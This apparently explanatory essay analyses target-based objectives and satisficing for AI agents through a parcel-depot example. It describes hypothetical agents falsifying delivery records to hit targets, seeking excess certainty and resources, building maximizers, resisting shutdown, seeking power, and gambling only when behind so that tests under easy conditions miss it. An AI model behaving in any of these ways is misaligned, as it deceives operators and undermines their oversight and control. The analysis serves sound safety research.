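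| Target | Score of the sure 50 | Score of the coin toss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 40 | 1 | 0.5 | Sure 50 |
| Exactly 60 | 0 | 0.5 | Coin toss |
| Uniform from 0 to 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |
| Lower of two uniform draws | 0.75 | 0.5 | Sure 50 |
| Higher of two uniform draws | 0.25 | 0.5 | Coin toss |

A target distribution with a single peak gives an S-shaped utility function, which gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. Suppose the density rises linearly from zero at x = 0 to a peak at x = 50, then falls linearly to zero at x = 100. Then U(x) is 2(x/100)² up to 50 and 1 − 2(1 − x/100)² above it. Below the peak, the agent prefers an even chance of 0 or 50 (expected utility 0.25) to a sure 25 (0.125). Above the peak, it prefers a sure 75 (0.875) to an even chance of 50 or 100 (0.75).

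Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found this pattern in experiments and built it into prospect theory, their account of how people actually choose. People tended to avoid risk over gains and seek it over losses, relative to some reference point, which LiCalzi identifies with the most likely target. People also weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, which would follow if they thought targets just below the reference point more likely than targets just above it. This explanation is possible, but the fit is not evidence that people actually think in terms of such distributions, because the equivalence guarantees that some target distribution will fit any bounded, increasing utility function.

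Greater uncertainty about the target makes the utility curve straighter. Bordley and LiCalzi consider a target with a normal distribution whose centre drifts at random over time. The distribution widens as the agent looks further ahead, so the agent becomes less risk-averse above the centre and less risk-seeking below it. In the limiting case where the target is spread evenly over the whole range, the agent maximizes the expected amount.

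### Goal programmes as random targets

Goal programming also has a reading in terms of utility. González-Pachón and Romero explain that weighted goal programming maximizes an additive utility function, in which each attribute contributes its own term. For an "at least" goal, the term rises in a straight line up to the target and is flat beyond it. Chebyshev goal programming corresponds to a minimax utility function, which depends only on the goal that is furthest from its target. (Strict priorities have no utility function at all when the top attribute is continuous.)

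In the equivalence theorem, a score is the probability of meeting a target. When the parcel depot aims for 100 deliveries and penalizes each missing parcel equally, 90 deliveries miss the target by 10% and score 0.9. A random target spread evenly between 0 and 100 gives the same score, because 90 deliveries meet it with probability 0.9. If the theorem's target were fixed at 100, 90 deliveries would score 0, the same as no deliveries. So the goal programmer's fixed target of 100 corresponds to a random target in the theorem.

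The depot's energy goal works the same way, with a random limit spread evenly between 50 and 100 units. Plans B and D then have these probabilities of meeting each goal:

- **Plan B:** 0.90 for deliveries, 1 for near misses and 1 for energy.
- **Plan D:** 0.96 for deliveries, 1 for near misses and 0.92 for energy.

The variants of goal programming differ in how they combine these numbers:

| What counts as success | Plan B | Plan D |
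|---|---|---|
| Meeting one goal, picked at random (weighted, equal weights) | 0.967 | 0.960 |
| Meeting all three goals, with independent targets | 0.900 | 0.883 |
| Meeting all three goals, with one draw that sets how strict they all are (Chebyshev) | 0.900 | 0.920 |

The last row matches the Chebyshev variant because a single draw sets the strictness of all three tests, so a plan that passes its hardest test also passes the others. Its chance of passing all three is therefore the lowest of its individual chances. The weighted programme selects B and the Chebyshev programme selects D, as they did with percentage deviations. Bordley and Kirkwood's *Multiattribute Preference Analysis with Performance Targets* (2004) also describes the target-based approach as generalizing common forms of goal programming.

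### Meeting all the targets or any of them

With several attributes, the designer has to say which combinations of targets count as success. If the targets are independent, the two simplest rules for a known outcome are:

- Meet all: U = U₁ × U₂ × … × U_q
- Meet any: U = 1 − (1 − U₁) × (1 − U₂) × … × (1 − U_q)

Here Uᵢ is the probability that the outcome meets target i. Engineers use the same formulas to calculate the probability that a machine works. A machine with its parts in series works only if every part works, while one with its parts in parallel works if any part does.

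The "meet all" and "meet any" rules lead to very different priorities. A plan with a 90% chance of meeting each of ten independent targets has only a 35% chance of meeting them all, but is almost certain to meet at least one. Under "meet all", a single unreachable target gives every plan a score of 0, so the agent has no basis for choosing between them. A goal programme would still favour the plan with the smallest miss. Under "meet any", one certain success makes the other targets irrelevant. An agent that has to meet either a delivery target or a safety target can make sure it meets the delivery target and ignore safety.

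More complicated rules are possible. In an example from Bordley and LiCalzi, a house is worth buying if its price is reasonable, or if its location and facilities are both satisfactory. If these conditions are independent, with probabilities of 0.5 for the price, 0.8 for the location and 0.5 for the facilities, the house is worth buying with probability 1 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.7.

The same formulas apply when several people judge a single amount. Suppose two people have independent targets, each uniform from 0 to 100. Each is indifferent between the sure 50 and the coin toss. If the group has to satisfy both of them, the sure 50 succeeds with probability 0.25 and the coin toss with probability 0.5, so the group chooses the coin toss. If satisfying one of them is enough, the sure 50 succeeds with probability 0.75 and the coin toss still with probability 0.5, so the group takes the sure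 50. The rule for combining targets can therefore, on its own, give a group an attitude to risk that none of its members has.

Correlation between results matters too. Suppose a plan has a 50% chance of meeting each of two fixed targets:

| How the two results are related | Meets both | Meets at least one | Average number met |
|---|---|---|---|
| They succeed or fail together | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| They are independent | 25% | 75% | 1 |
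| One succeeds exactly when the other fails | 0% | 100% | 1 |

An agent that must meet both of two targets prefers results that move together, while one that needs to meet only one prefers results that move in opposite directions. An additive utility function does not account for this dependence, and neither would a weighted goal programme that minimized expected deviations. Tsetlin and Winkler's *Decision Making with Multiattribute Performance Targets* (2007) analyses when more dependence helps and when it hurts. One example is a new product whose cost, quality and features have to match the best that competitors offer, so the targets are also uncertain and may depend on one another.

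With more than one attribute, separate targets cannot reproduce every utility function. Suppose utility depends only on which of two targets an outcome meets. If meeting both is worth more than the sum of meeting each alone, improving one attribute can never reduce the value of improving the other. It can never increase that value if meeting both is worth less than the sum. Separate targets therefore cannot represent the preferences of someone for whom two attributes reinforce each other at low levels and substitute for each other at high levels. *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* (2006), also by Tsetlin and Winkler, shows that the equivalence holds for some well-known classes of utility function but not in general.

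A single target for the whole outcome avoids this problem. Castagnoli and Li Calzi allow outcomes of any kind, as long as the agent can rank them. The target is then a position in that ranking, and the one-attribute theorem applies again.

### When the target depends on the outcome

The proof requires the target to be independent of the outcome, which is often not the case in practice. Suppose an investor needs a return of 3% if inflation is low and 9% if it is high, and both are equally likely. Fund A returns 4% under low inflation and 10% under high inflation, so it always meets the target. Fund B returns 10% under low inflation and 4% under high inflation, so it meets the target only half the time. Both funds offer an even chance of 4% or 10%, so any utility function that depends only on the return ranks them equally.

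*Benchmarking real-valued acts* (Castagnoli and LiCalzi, 2006) bases its result for dependent targets on Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that if two options give the same outcome in some event, that shared outcome cannot affect which option is better. Given at least three states of the world that matter to the agent, and some technical conditions, preferences satisfy the principle exactly when the agent maximizes its probability of meeting a target that may depend on the state. Mathematically, this is state-dependent expected utility, in which the score for an outcome can vary with the state. For example, a 4% return could score 1 when inflation is low and 0 when it is high.

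A dependent target can make an agent depart from ordinary expected utility, though the agent still maximizes a sum of scores. For ordinary expected utility, the agent's preferences must also satisfy tradeoff consistency. Roughly, if two improvements are equally valuable in one state, they must be equally valuable in every other state that matters.

Sometimes changing the units is enough to restore independence. If inflation is 1% in the low case and 7% in the high case, the investor needs a return of about 2% after inflation in both. After inflation, fund A earns about 3% in both cases, while fund B earns either 9% or −3%, so ordinary expected utility can distinguish the two funds.

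Dependence between payoffs and the target can also make an option with generally higher payoffs less likely to meet the target. De Santis, Fantozzi and Spizzichino (2013) give an example in *Relations Between Stochastic Orderings and Generalized Stochastic Precedence* with five independent draws from the same continuous distribution. The target is the lower of the first two draws. One option pays the higher of those two, so it always meets the target. Another pays the highest of the other three, which gives it a better chance of exceeding any fixed level, but it misses the target whenever the first two draws are the two highest of the five, which happens one time in ten.

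They also give a formula for a target and an outcome that are jointly normal. If μ stands for a mean, σ for a standard deviation, ρ for the correlation and Φ for the standard normal distribution function, then

P(X ≥ T) = Φ((μ_X − μ_T) / √(σ_X² + σ_T² − 2ρσ_Xσ_T))

Suppose the outcome averages 55 and the target 50, both with a standard deviation of 10. The chance of meeting the target is about 64% if the two are independent and 87% if their correlation is 0.9. If the outcome averages only 45, the same correlation lowers the chance from 36% to 13%. An agent that is ahead of its target on average therefore gains by copying whatever moves the target, while an agent that is behind gains by doing something different. For example, an investment manager who is ahead of an index on average can become more likely to beat it by holding nearly the same shares.

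The target might depend on the option. Castagnoli and Li Calzi use such targets to reinterpret a model in which preferences can violate one of the axioms of expected utility. In their reading, the agent expects a lower target when the option is more attractive. Bordley and LiCalzi describe the opposite tendency, in which people raise their targets when their prospects are good. In an extreme case, the target is always the option's own average. A sure 0 then meets its target just as reliably as a sure 100, so the agent has no reason to prefer the 100. However, moving the target only part of the way towards the result doesn't change whether the agent meets it. If the target was 60 and the result is 40, an agent that lowers its target to 50 has still missed.

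### Asking people for targets

If targets and utilities lead to the same choices, the reason to prefer one over the other is convenience. Bordley and LiCalzi argue that targets are easier to elicit because people need to understand only probability, not the more obscure utility scale. A person can draw a curve showing how likely each level is to be the one they need, and the area under the curve up to x gives U(x). Organizations also already set and monitor targets.

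Groups may also find targets easier to discuss than utility functions. Bordley and LiCalzi imagine three executives who put the lowest acceptable pre-tax profit at 8–12%, 9–11% and 10–14%. If all three are estimating the same company target, they can compare their evidence and average their probabilities. If each has a personal target, their interests conflict, and evidence won't settle the disagreement. Their utility functions alone would not show which case applies.

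These arguments are plausible, but Bordley and LiCalzi present them as potential advantages and don't test them. A person who draws the curve may also confuse the level they need with the level they expect to get. For an AI system this would be a serious mistake, since a forecast of 130 deliveries doesn't mean 100 would be too few.

Most people would probably give a single number instead of a utility curve, which leaves out much of what they prefer. Suppose an operator whose true utility is 1 − (1 − x/100)² tells an agent to reach 40. The agent prefers a sure 41, which is certain to meet the target, to a gamble with a 95% chance of 100 and a 5% chance of 0. The operator's expected utility is 0.65 for the sure 41 and 0.95 for the gamble, so the agent has picked the worse option.

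Abbas and Matheson study this problem in companies, where executives give managers fixed targets. For each gamble they calculate an "aspiration equivalent", the fixed target that the gamble meets with a probability equal to its expected utility. In one example, the outcome lies between $0 and $200, most likely near $100, and the decision-maker is strongly risk-averse. The expected utility is about 0.90 and the aspiration equivalent is about $44. If the executive sets such a target for every gamble, a manager who picks the gamble most likely to meet its own target maximizes the executive's expected utility. But the executive needs the full utility function to calculate these targets, so someone still has to specify it.

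### Which maximizers remain possible

The equivalence does not hold for unbounded utility functions, because they cannot be rescaled to fit between 0 and 1. For example, if utility equals the number of parcels and that number has no upper limit, no probability distribution for the target matches the utility function. Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that Savage's axioms also exclude unbounded utilities.

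This provides very little protection against an AI system that maximizes, since any realistic range of outcomes is limited. Castagnoli and Li Calzi observe that even a utility function with no upper bound can be rescaled over such a range. Suppose an agent wants to deliver as many parcels as possible and can deliver at most a billion. Its utility is equivalent to the probability of meeting a target that is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to a billion. Each extra parcel raises that probability by one in a billion, so the agent is not certain of success until it has delivered all billion.

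Replacing "maximize deliveries" with "maximize the chance of meeting the delivery target" may change nothing. If the designer doesn't know how many parcels are enough and cautiously treats every possible number as equally likely, the new objective is exactly equivalent to the original. To make 100 parcels sufficient, the designer has to choose a distribution that puts no probability on targets above 100.

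Even that agent maximizes a probability. It prefers a 99.99% chance of delivering 100 parcels to a 99.9% chance, no matter how much the improvement worsens things that the target leaves out. As with strict safety priorities, the designer can avoid this by deciding what probability is good enough, such as 99%.

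## Where does a target reduce the pressure toward extreme actions?

An agent whose score is min(x, t), where x is the number of parcels delivered and t is the target, has no reason to take risks or do damage to deliver more than t parcels. The target works best when an acceptable plan can reach it reliably. It works much less well when only an unacceptable plan can reach it, or when the agent can always make success a little more certain.

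### Indifference beyond the target

Under a saturated objective such as min(x, t), every option that reaches t gets the same maximum score. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) illustrates the same kind of tie with a traveller who wants a hotel room for no more than $150. Rooms at $149, $100 and $1 are equally good by this test, and a rewards programme makes no difference because it isn't among the traveller's aspirations.

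Indifference between all prices under a limit would be a defect for most travellers, but it is more useful when price is an unreliable measure. A $1 room, for example, probably has something wrong with it or with its listing. Someone who minimizes the price will always book that room, while someone with a $150 limit has no reason to prefer it or to avoid it.

Saturation also limits how much an agent can gain by cheating. Suppose the best honest plan delivers 90 parcels and a dishonest one records 400. A maximizer gains 310 by cheating, so an expected penalty of 50 for false records won't stop it. With a target of 100, cheating gains only 10 and the same penalty is enough. A designer who can't detect every false record may therefore still deter an agent with a target.

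A two-sided target also penalizes excess. If deliveries should be between 90 and 130, a plan that records 400 ranks below one that delivers 90. But a two-sided target can also give the agent more reason to control its surroundings. Suppose daily deliveries follow a normal distribution with a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 5. To be 99.9% sure of at least 100, the agent can raise the mean to about 115. To be 99.9% sure of between 100 and 120, it has to cut the standard deviation to about 3, which means controlling more of what makes deliveries vary from day to day.

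### A plan that falsifies the record

Suppose the parcel depot has a sixth plan. Plan F records 400 deliveries by marking undelivered parcels as delivered, and it has 2 near misses and uses 45 units of energy. An agent that maximizes recorded deliveries picks F. A goal programme may pick it too, depending on the targets:

| Deliveries | Near misses | Energy | Plans that meet all three targets |
|---|---|---|---|
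| At least 100 | At most 2 | At most 50 | F |
| At least 90 | At most 2 | At most 50 | B, F |
| At least 100 | At most 2 | At most 60 | A, E, F |
| 90 to 130 | At most 2 | At most 50 | B |

Each honest plan misses at least one of the operator's original targets, shown in the top row, so F is the only plan with no unwanted deviations. The weighted, lexicographic and Chebyshev variants all select it, for any positive weights and any order of priorities. The agent had as much reason to falsify the record as a maximizer would, even though the targets looked moderate.

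Lowering the delivery target to 90 lets honest plan B tie with F, and the tie-breaking rule then decides:

- A random choice selects F half the time.
- A rule that rewards results better than the targets selects F, which on paper has 310 more deliveries than B and uses 5 fewer units of energy. The extra step that guarantees Pareto efficiency has the same effect.
- A rule that favours the plan closest to the depot's normal practice selects B, provided the depot normally delivers its parcels.

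Relaxing the energy target instead produces a tie between A, E and F. If the designer breaks the tie by choosing the option with the fewest near misses, E wins with one. But this is partly luck, because a van that never leaves the depot can't have a near miss on the road. A version of F that keeps more vans in the depot could easily record no near misses and win.

The two-sided target in the last row excludes F only because F overstates the number of deliveries by so much. If the agent can choose how many parcels to mark as delivered, it can falsely record 100 and stay within the range, so an upper limit excludes only false counts that exceed it.

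So whether a target helps depends on whether acceptable plans can meet it and on how the agent breaks ties. A designer can check both before running the agent by listing some plans known to be acceptable and confirming that at least one meets every target. Leaving a margin would be sensible, since plan B exactly meets the target of 90 deliveries.

### Making sure of the target

B and F tie only if both are certain to reach 90. Suppose bad weather cuts B's deliveries to 80 on one day in twenty, while F records 400 in any weather. B then has a 95% chance of meeting the target and F has 100%, so an agent that maximizes its probability of success picks F. An agent that maximizes the expected value of min(x, 90) also picks F, because that value is 89.5 for B and 90 for F. False records will often have this advantage, because they don't depend on weather, traffic or anything else outside the agent's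 control.

Gallow finds a similar bias in *Instrumental Divergence*. Even when an agent's desires are selected at random, instrumental rationality favours choices that leave less to chance.

Honest plans have the problem too, because an agent that maximizes its probability of success always prefers even a slightly higher probability. *Mild optimization*, a reference article on AI alignment, gives the example of an agent whose task is to paint one car pink. If turning all reachable matter into pink cars made it slightly more likely that at least one car was pink, that would be the agent's best plan.

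*Superintelligence 12*, a summary of a chapter of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, recounts how he made the same point with an agent that has to make ten paperclips. Once it has apparently made them, the agent gains more by becoming surer that there really are ten than by stopping. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, gives the example of an AI that has to clean the dust from exactly one room and uses a large share of the world's resources to recheck its work.

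These examples assume that the agent loses no utility by seeking extra certainty. Suppose instead that success is worth 100 points, the chance of failure is 0.1%, and each check halves that chance but carries a penalty of 0.01 points. Before the penalty, the first three checks add 0.05, 0.025 and 0.0125 points to the expected score. A fourth would add only about 0.006, less than the penalty, so the agent stops. Without the penalty it would never stop. Saturation has an advantage here over maximizing deliveries, because the value of extra certainty shrinks towards zero, while the ten-thousandth extra parcel can be worth as much as the first. Even a small penalty on resource use can therefore restrain the agent.

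The penalty for using resources has to cover the ones the agent actually uses. A goal of using at most 50 units of energy doesn't penalize the first 50, so the agent will use all of them if each one makes meeting the delivery target any more likely. The designer may also have included no penalty for blocking a road or borrowing drivers from another depot. A 6 p.m. deadline reduces effort after that time, since nothing the agent does then can change whether 100 parcels arrived by 6 p.m., but it doesn't limit what the agent does beforehand.

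It is less clear how far this leads an agent to seek power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models an expected-utility maximizer whose preferences over a finite set of final outcomes are drawn at random. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but an agent's options often can't be ranked by power without knowing something about its goals. The claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

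Every utility function in Tarsney's model is bounded, so putting an upper limit on utility isn't enough to remove the incentive to gain power. Saturation also makes many outcomes tie for best, which would be unusual in a utility function drawn at random. An agent that can already reach its target with certainty gains nothing from more power, but the incentive returns if success is uncertain and more power would make it more likely.

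Accepting any plan with, say, a 95% chance of success removes the reward for extra certainty. But *Mild optimization* points out that this rule doesn't exclude extreme plans, because a plan with a 99.999999% chance also passes.

### Why a satisficer might build a maximizer

Some plans that pass such a test involve creating a maximizer. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) considers an agent whose utility is the number of paperclips and whose target is an expected utility of 9. It can stop when it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. It doesn't need to make more or keep counting, so it seems to avoid both the maximizer's excess and the endless checking.

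Armstrong's argument against it is short:

1. A maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes doesn't.
2. Expected utility is therefore at least as high if the agent becomes a maximizer as if it remains a satisficer.
3. If some complicated strategy would reach the target, the agent can also reach it by turning itself into a maximizer and letting the maximizer carry out the strategy.
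4. For an agent that can modify itself, this may well be the easier way.

Armstrong concludes that, without very well-designed rules against it, we should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

The argument shows that a satisficer may become a maximizer, but not that it would generally prefer to. If its present plan already has an expected utility of 9, becoming a maximizer gains it nothing. A commenter, BruceyB, gave an example in which the agent must become a maximizer to meet its target. Sally the Satisficer, who wants an expected 9 paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take a prize of 9 or refuse it and get 10. As a satisficer she will take the 9, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would refuse the 9 and get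 10, so she would expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9.

Another commenter noticed that Sally could avoid this by choosing a whole strategy in advance, including refusing the first prize. Armstrong agreed but replied that she would then be acting like a maximizer. That is true when only the best strategy reaches the target. When several strategies reach it, an agent that chooses whole strategies can still pick among them with its original tie-breaking rule, so it doesn't have to act like a maximizer.

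Much of the discussion was really about what a satisficer is. The commenters distinguished two formulas:

min(E[x], 9) and E[min(x, 9)]

The formula on the left caps the expected number of paperclips, and the one on the right caps the number in each outcome before averaging. Suppose a gamble has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips and otherwise produces none. Its expected number is 10, so it gets the maximum score under the left formula but almost nothing under the right one, where even the winning outcome counts as only 9. An agent that uses the formula on the right would choose nine certain paperclips over the gamble. It would also have no reason to become an ordinary paperclip maximizer, which would take the gamble. In Sally's game, it would expect 8.5 whether it took the 9 or held out for the 10.

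Armstrong answered that this agent is already a maximizer with a bounded utility function, and that the remaining dispute was linguistic. The difference still matters to a designer, because an agent that caps the value of each outcome has no use for enormous gambles but always gains from extra certainty, whereas an agent content with an expected 9 can stop checking but may accept such a gamble.

Two attempts to repair the satisficer ran into trouble or changed its character:

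- If the agent must also keep its expected utility above the threshold in future, Armstrong thinks it will blind itself or switch itself off once it gets there, so that no bad news can ever arrive.
- If the agent wants the expected number to be more than 8 but less than 11, it has a reason not to become a maximizer, which would overshoot. But it is again maximizing a utility function, one that penalizes excess.

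A different commenter suggested that several targets would help, because maximizing one quantity can ruin an agent's chances of meeting its target for another. Armstrong replied that several targets reduce to one if the agent subtracts each target from its quantity and requires the smallest result to have a positive expected value. This resembles Chebyshev goal programming, which also depends only on the worst goal. But the reduction isn't exact. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two quantities ends up 3 above its target and which ends up 1 below. Each is 1 above its target on average, but the smaller result is always −1, so the plan fails the combined test.

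The commenter also argued, more convincingly, that the more quantities an agent has to look after, the harder it is to neglect something else people value, because that thing is more likely to be connected to a quantity on the list. This supports the goal programmer's habit of measuring many attributes, though the depot's three were too few to expose plan F.

### Would it trust what it builds?

A satisficer can also leave itself unchanged and build a separate maximizer to do the work. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this with a lazy person who can create a much harder-working servant. Even someone who doesn't mind work might find building the servant about as easy as doing the job. One of Armstrong's commenters had raised the related worry that the servant may continue unsupervised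 after its creator is satisfied.

Salib argues that AI systems have a reason to avoid building such servants, because a more capable successor threatens its creator for the same reasons that a highly capable AI threatens people. In Salib's example, a paperclip-making AI builds a more powerful AI to collect steel, and the new system begins to dismantle the hardware on which its creator runs. Copying the creator's objective may not help, because if each AI gets credit only for the paperclips it makes itself, the two compete for the same resources. Salib expects AI systems with roughly human-level abilities to recognize this danger before they can solve it, and so to prefer a pause in self-improvement.

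The risk that a servant will turn on its creator deters a satisficer less than a maximizer. A satisficer that needs a 95% chance of nine paperclips can accept a servant that has a 96% chance of making them and then turns on it. The servant's goals matter to it only if they put the nine paperclips at risk. Salib extends the argument that this risk deters an agent to systems that rewrite their own code, but an agent that only deletes its stopping rule keeps the same goal and much the same abilities, so it has less to fear from the result.

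A designer could try to forbid the agent from creating maximizers, or count the work of anything it creates as its own, but it is hard to decide what these rules should cover. *Mild optimization* notes that even a thermostat pushes part of the world towards a particular state, and that an agent's own reasoning has many steps where taking the highest-ranked solution is as easy as taking a random good one. The article describes satisficing as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, meaning that a satisficer can approve of remaining one but can equally approve of becoming something else.

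Training might discourage an AI from doing too much. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement imagines a large international effort to penalize an AI for doing too much on practice problems, and predicts that this would produce a superficial fix that wouldn't survive in a superintelligence, mainly because "push the world in this direction" is a simpler and more stable structure for planning than "push a little, and don't build anything that pushes harder". The supplement supports this prediction about what training tends to produce mostly with analogies. Its commercial argument, that a persistent agent is worth more to customers than one that gives up early, is easier to assess.

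### When a modest target still causes conflict

An agent with a limited goal can still come into conflict with people. Suppose a depot's agent must deliver 100 parcels every day and the operator decides to close the depot. Deliveries would fall to zero, and the agent would lose as much as any other agent that valued those 100 parcels. A target removes the reward for exceeding it, but shutting the agent down causes a shortfall. A goal that covers only today's deliveries would give the agent no reason to resist being shut down tomorrow.

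*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, also from the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that a single unlimited preference makes an AI's preferences unlimited overall. People want only so much oxygen, but many would go on improving the world for as long as it was easy. The same holds for a goal programme. If the depot's agent has a delivery target of 90 but breaks ties by using as little energy as possible, it prefers F, which uses 45 units, to B, which uses 50. It would prefer a plan that met the target with 10 units to either. Meeting the delivery target doesn't remove the pressure toward extremes if another part of the objective still rewards them.

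The supplement adds that a goal can have a limit and still demand a great deal. An AI that needed only the resources of one solar system might take ours. It might also harm people incidentally while collecting what it needs, or see them as a threat because they could build a rival. These arguments concern a superintelligence with no regard for people, so they have little bearing on a depot scheduler, but they do show that a finite target can be large.

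When an AI's unintended preferences take few resources to satisfy, people may be able to reduce conflict with the AI by satisfying them. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* considers doing this for preferences such as not being deprecated. Satisfying them might reduce reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its scoring, but it might also make the AI try less hard or leave its behavior to be driven by more ambitious goals. Redwood Research doesn't regard this as a permanent solution, because AIs that become vastly more powerful than humanity would still be at high risk of taking control.

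### Four designs that share a name

People use "satisficer" for agents that work in quite different ways, and this explains much of the disagreement about whether targets make them safe. The table shows how four designs respond to the main objections:

| Design | Making success more certain | Becoming or building a maximizer | B has a 95% chance, F has 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize the expected value of min(x, t) | Always a gain | Already maximizes, and may build a stronger agent with the same capped goal | Picks F |
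| Maximize the probability that x reaches t | Always a gain | Already maximizes, and may build an agent better at succeeding | Picks F |
| Take the first acceptable option | Allowed but not rewarded | Allowed if the search finds it first | Picks whichever it finds first |
| Choose at random among acceptable options | Allowed but not rewarded | Allowed, with a chance that depends on the other options | Picks F half the time |

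The last two rows assume that a 90% chance of success is acceptable. All four designs can conflict with people over a target that takes a lot of resources to meet, and all four choose F if no other action is good enough.

The top two designs are easy to confuse because neither assigns extra value to gains above the target, but they differ below it. With a target of 100 parcels, an agent that maximizes the expected value of min(x, t) prefers a guaranteed 99 parcels to a coin toss between 100 and 0, while an agent that maximizes the probability of reaching the target prefers the coin toss. Bounding utility therefore doesn't by itself make an agent gamble for the target.

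An agent that takes the first acceptable option is the closest to Simon's original idea. Its safety depends on the order in which it searches. If it starts with the depot's usual routes and considers unusual plans only when those fail, it will probably find B before F. If it starts with whatever takes the least effort, its first acceptable option may be to change a field in a database or launch a ready-made maximizer. The objection about excessive certainty hardly applies to this agent, but Armstrong's argument can apply fully.

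If the agent chooses at random among acceptable options, the risk depends on the proportion that are harmful. If one in a hundred is harmful, a single choice carries a 1% risk, but 100 independent choices carry a 63% risk of at least one harmful action. The risk also depends on how the designer counts options. If the agent lists nine ways to falsify the record and one honest plan, and all ten meet the target, it will falsify the record 90% of the time.

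Choosing at random among acceptable outcomes doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to seek power either. Suppose there are four possible final outcomes. One follows if the agent hands back control of the depot, and the other three are available only if it keeps control. If each outcome is equally likely to be acceptable, an agent that picks an acceptable outcome at random will keep control three times out of four, as often as a maximizer with a randomly chosen favourite outcome. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* extends earlier results about optimal agents to a range of other decision rules, including some that are far from optimal.

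The three-in-four figure depends on knowing nothing about the target, but a designer normally chooses it with some care. The figure also depends on the agent choosing among final outcomes. An agent that picked individual actions at random would rarely complete the sequence of steps needed to gain or keep control. The agent could also give more weight to plans that trusted operators often use, just as the question-answering model mostly gave the good answer when it chose among passing answers by their usual frequency. Quantilizers build on this idea.

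## When does a target make an agent gamble?

An agent that has a safe way to reach its target has no reason to take risks. If every safe plan falls short, and the agent's score depends only on whether it reaches the target, it has nothing to lose by gambling and may take risks that an ordinary maximizer would refuse.

### Nothing to lose below the target

Like Simon's scheme of satisfactory outcomes, an all-or-nothing objective scores 1 for any outcome that reaches the target t and 0 for any other, so the expected score is the probability of success. All failures score the same, however bad they are. Suppose the parcel depot needs 100 deliveries and its agent has two plans, each with a 30% chance of success. If the first fails, 95 parcels still arrive, but if the second fails, the vans crash and nothing arrives. Both plans have an expected score of 0.3, and if the second had a 31% chance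 of success, the agent would choose it.

The agent also gains from variance when it expects to fall short. If deliveries follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the standard normal distribution function Φ again gives the chance of success:

P(X ≥ t) = Φ((μ − t) / σ)

A larger σ moves the fraction closer to zero, which raises the probability towards one half when μ is below t and lowers it when μ is above t.

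| Standard deviation | Chance of 100 deliveries if the average is 90 | Chance if the average is 110 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 98% |
| 10 | 16% | 84% |
| 20 | 31% | 69% |

An agent that is behind will even accept a lower average in exchange for more variance. A plan that averages 85 deliveries with a standard deviation of 30 has the same 31% chance of reaching a target of 100 as one that averages 90 with a standard deviation of 20.

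### Bold play

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage worked out the classic case in the 1960s. A gambler holds $25, needs $100 and can bet any amount at even money on a roulette wheel, winning each bet with probability 18/38. Play continues until the gambler has $100 or nothing. Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, an exposition of their book, compares two strategies:

- **Timid play** stakes $1 each time. If p is the chance of winning a bet and q = 1 − p, the chance of getting from x to a is ((q/p)ˣ − 1) / ((q/p)ᵃ − 1). For this gambler it is about 0.03%.
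- **Bold play** stakes everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. The gambler has to win twice in a row, which happens with probability (18/38)², or about 22%.

Large bets do better because the gambler stakes less money in total, and each dollar staked loses about 5 cents on average. Bold play stakes about $49 in total on average, while timid play, which bets one dollar at a time, stakes about $474. The gambler ends with either $100 or nothing, so the probability of success is the average final amount divided by 100.

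Dubins and Savage proved that no strategy beats bold play at unfavourable odds, though some equal it. A gambler with $40, for example, can stake $10 to reach $50 instead of staking the whole $40, and the chance of eventually reaching $100 is still about 37%. But a gambler using one of these strategies also ends with the full target or nothing. Chen and colleagues (2005) report that bold play remains optimal in the even-money game when inflation keeps raising the target.

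Somebody who maximized expected money would keep the $25, since every bet loses on average. The gambler who needs $100 bets anyway and goes broke 78% of the time. In this game, the fixed target leads to riskier behaviour than maximizing expected money does.

If the gambler instead won each bet with probability 20/38, timid play would succeed about 93% of the time and bold play only 28%. Siegrist shows that timid play is optimal at favourable odds when there is a minimum bet. Being below the target is therefore not enough to make an agent gamble if it has a slow, reliable way to reach it. A deadline can remove that option. With time for only two bets, the gambler can turn $25 into $100 only by staking everything both times, whatever the odds. A depot agent with 40 parcels left and an hour to deliver them may be in much the same position.

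### Gambling only when behind

An agent that acts repeatedly can play safe while it is ahead and gamble once it falls behind. *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2011) studies agents that maximize the probability that their total reward reaches a set level. One of its motivating examples is a driver with a plane to catch, who cares much more about arriving in time than about the average journey time.

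In their smallest example, the agent needs a total reward of at least 0 after two steps. The first step gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability. At the second, the agent chooses between a safe action that gives 0 and a gamble that gives +1 or −2 with equal probability.

| Policy | Chance of reaching 0 | Average total | Worst total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play safe | 50% | 0 | −1 |
| Always gamble | 50% | −0.5 | −3 |
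| Gamble only after a loss | 75% | −0.25 | −3 |

The policy with the best chance of success takes a losing bet exactly when the agent is behind. To follow it, the agent has to know its running total as well as its current state. Xu and Mannor prove that using any other information about the past or choosing at random does not improve the chance of success.

This makes the gambling easy to miss in testing. An agent that is comfortably ahead chooses the safe action every time, so it could look cautious in tests under easy conditions. To reveal the gambling, a tester needs to start the agent in a position from which no safe action can reach the target.

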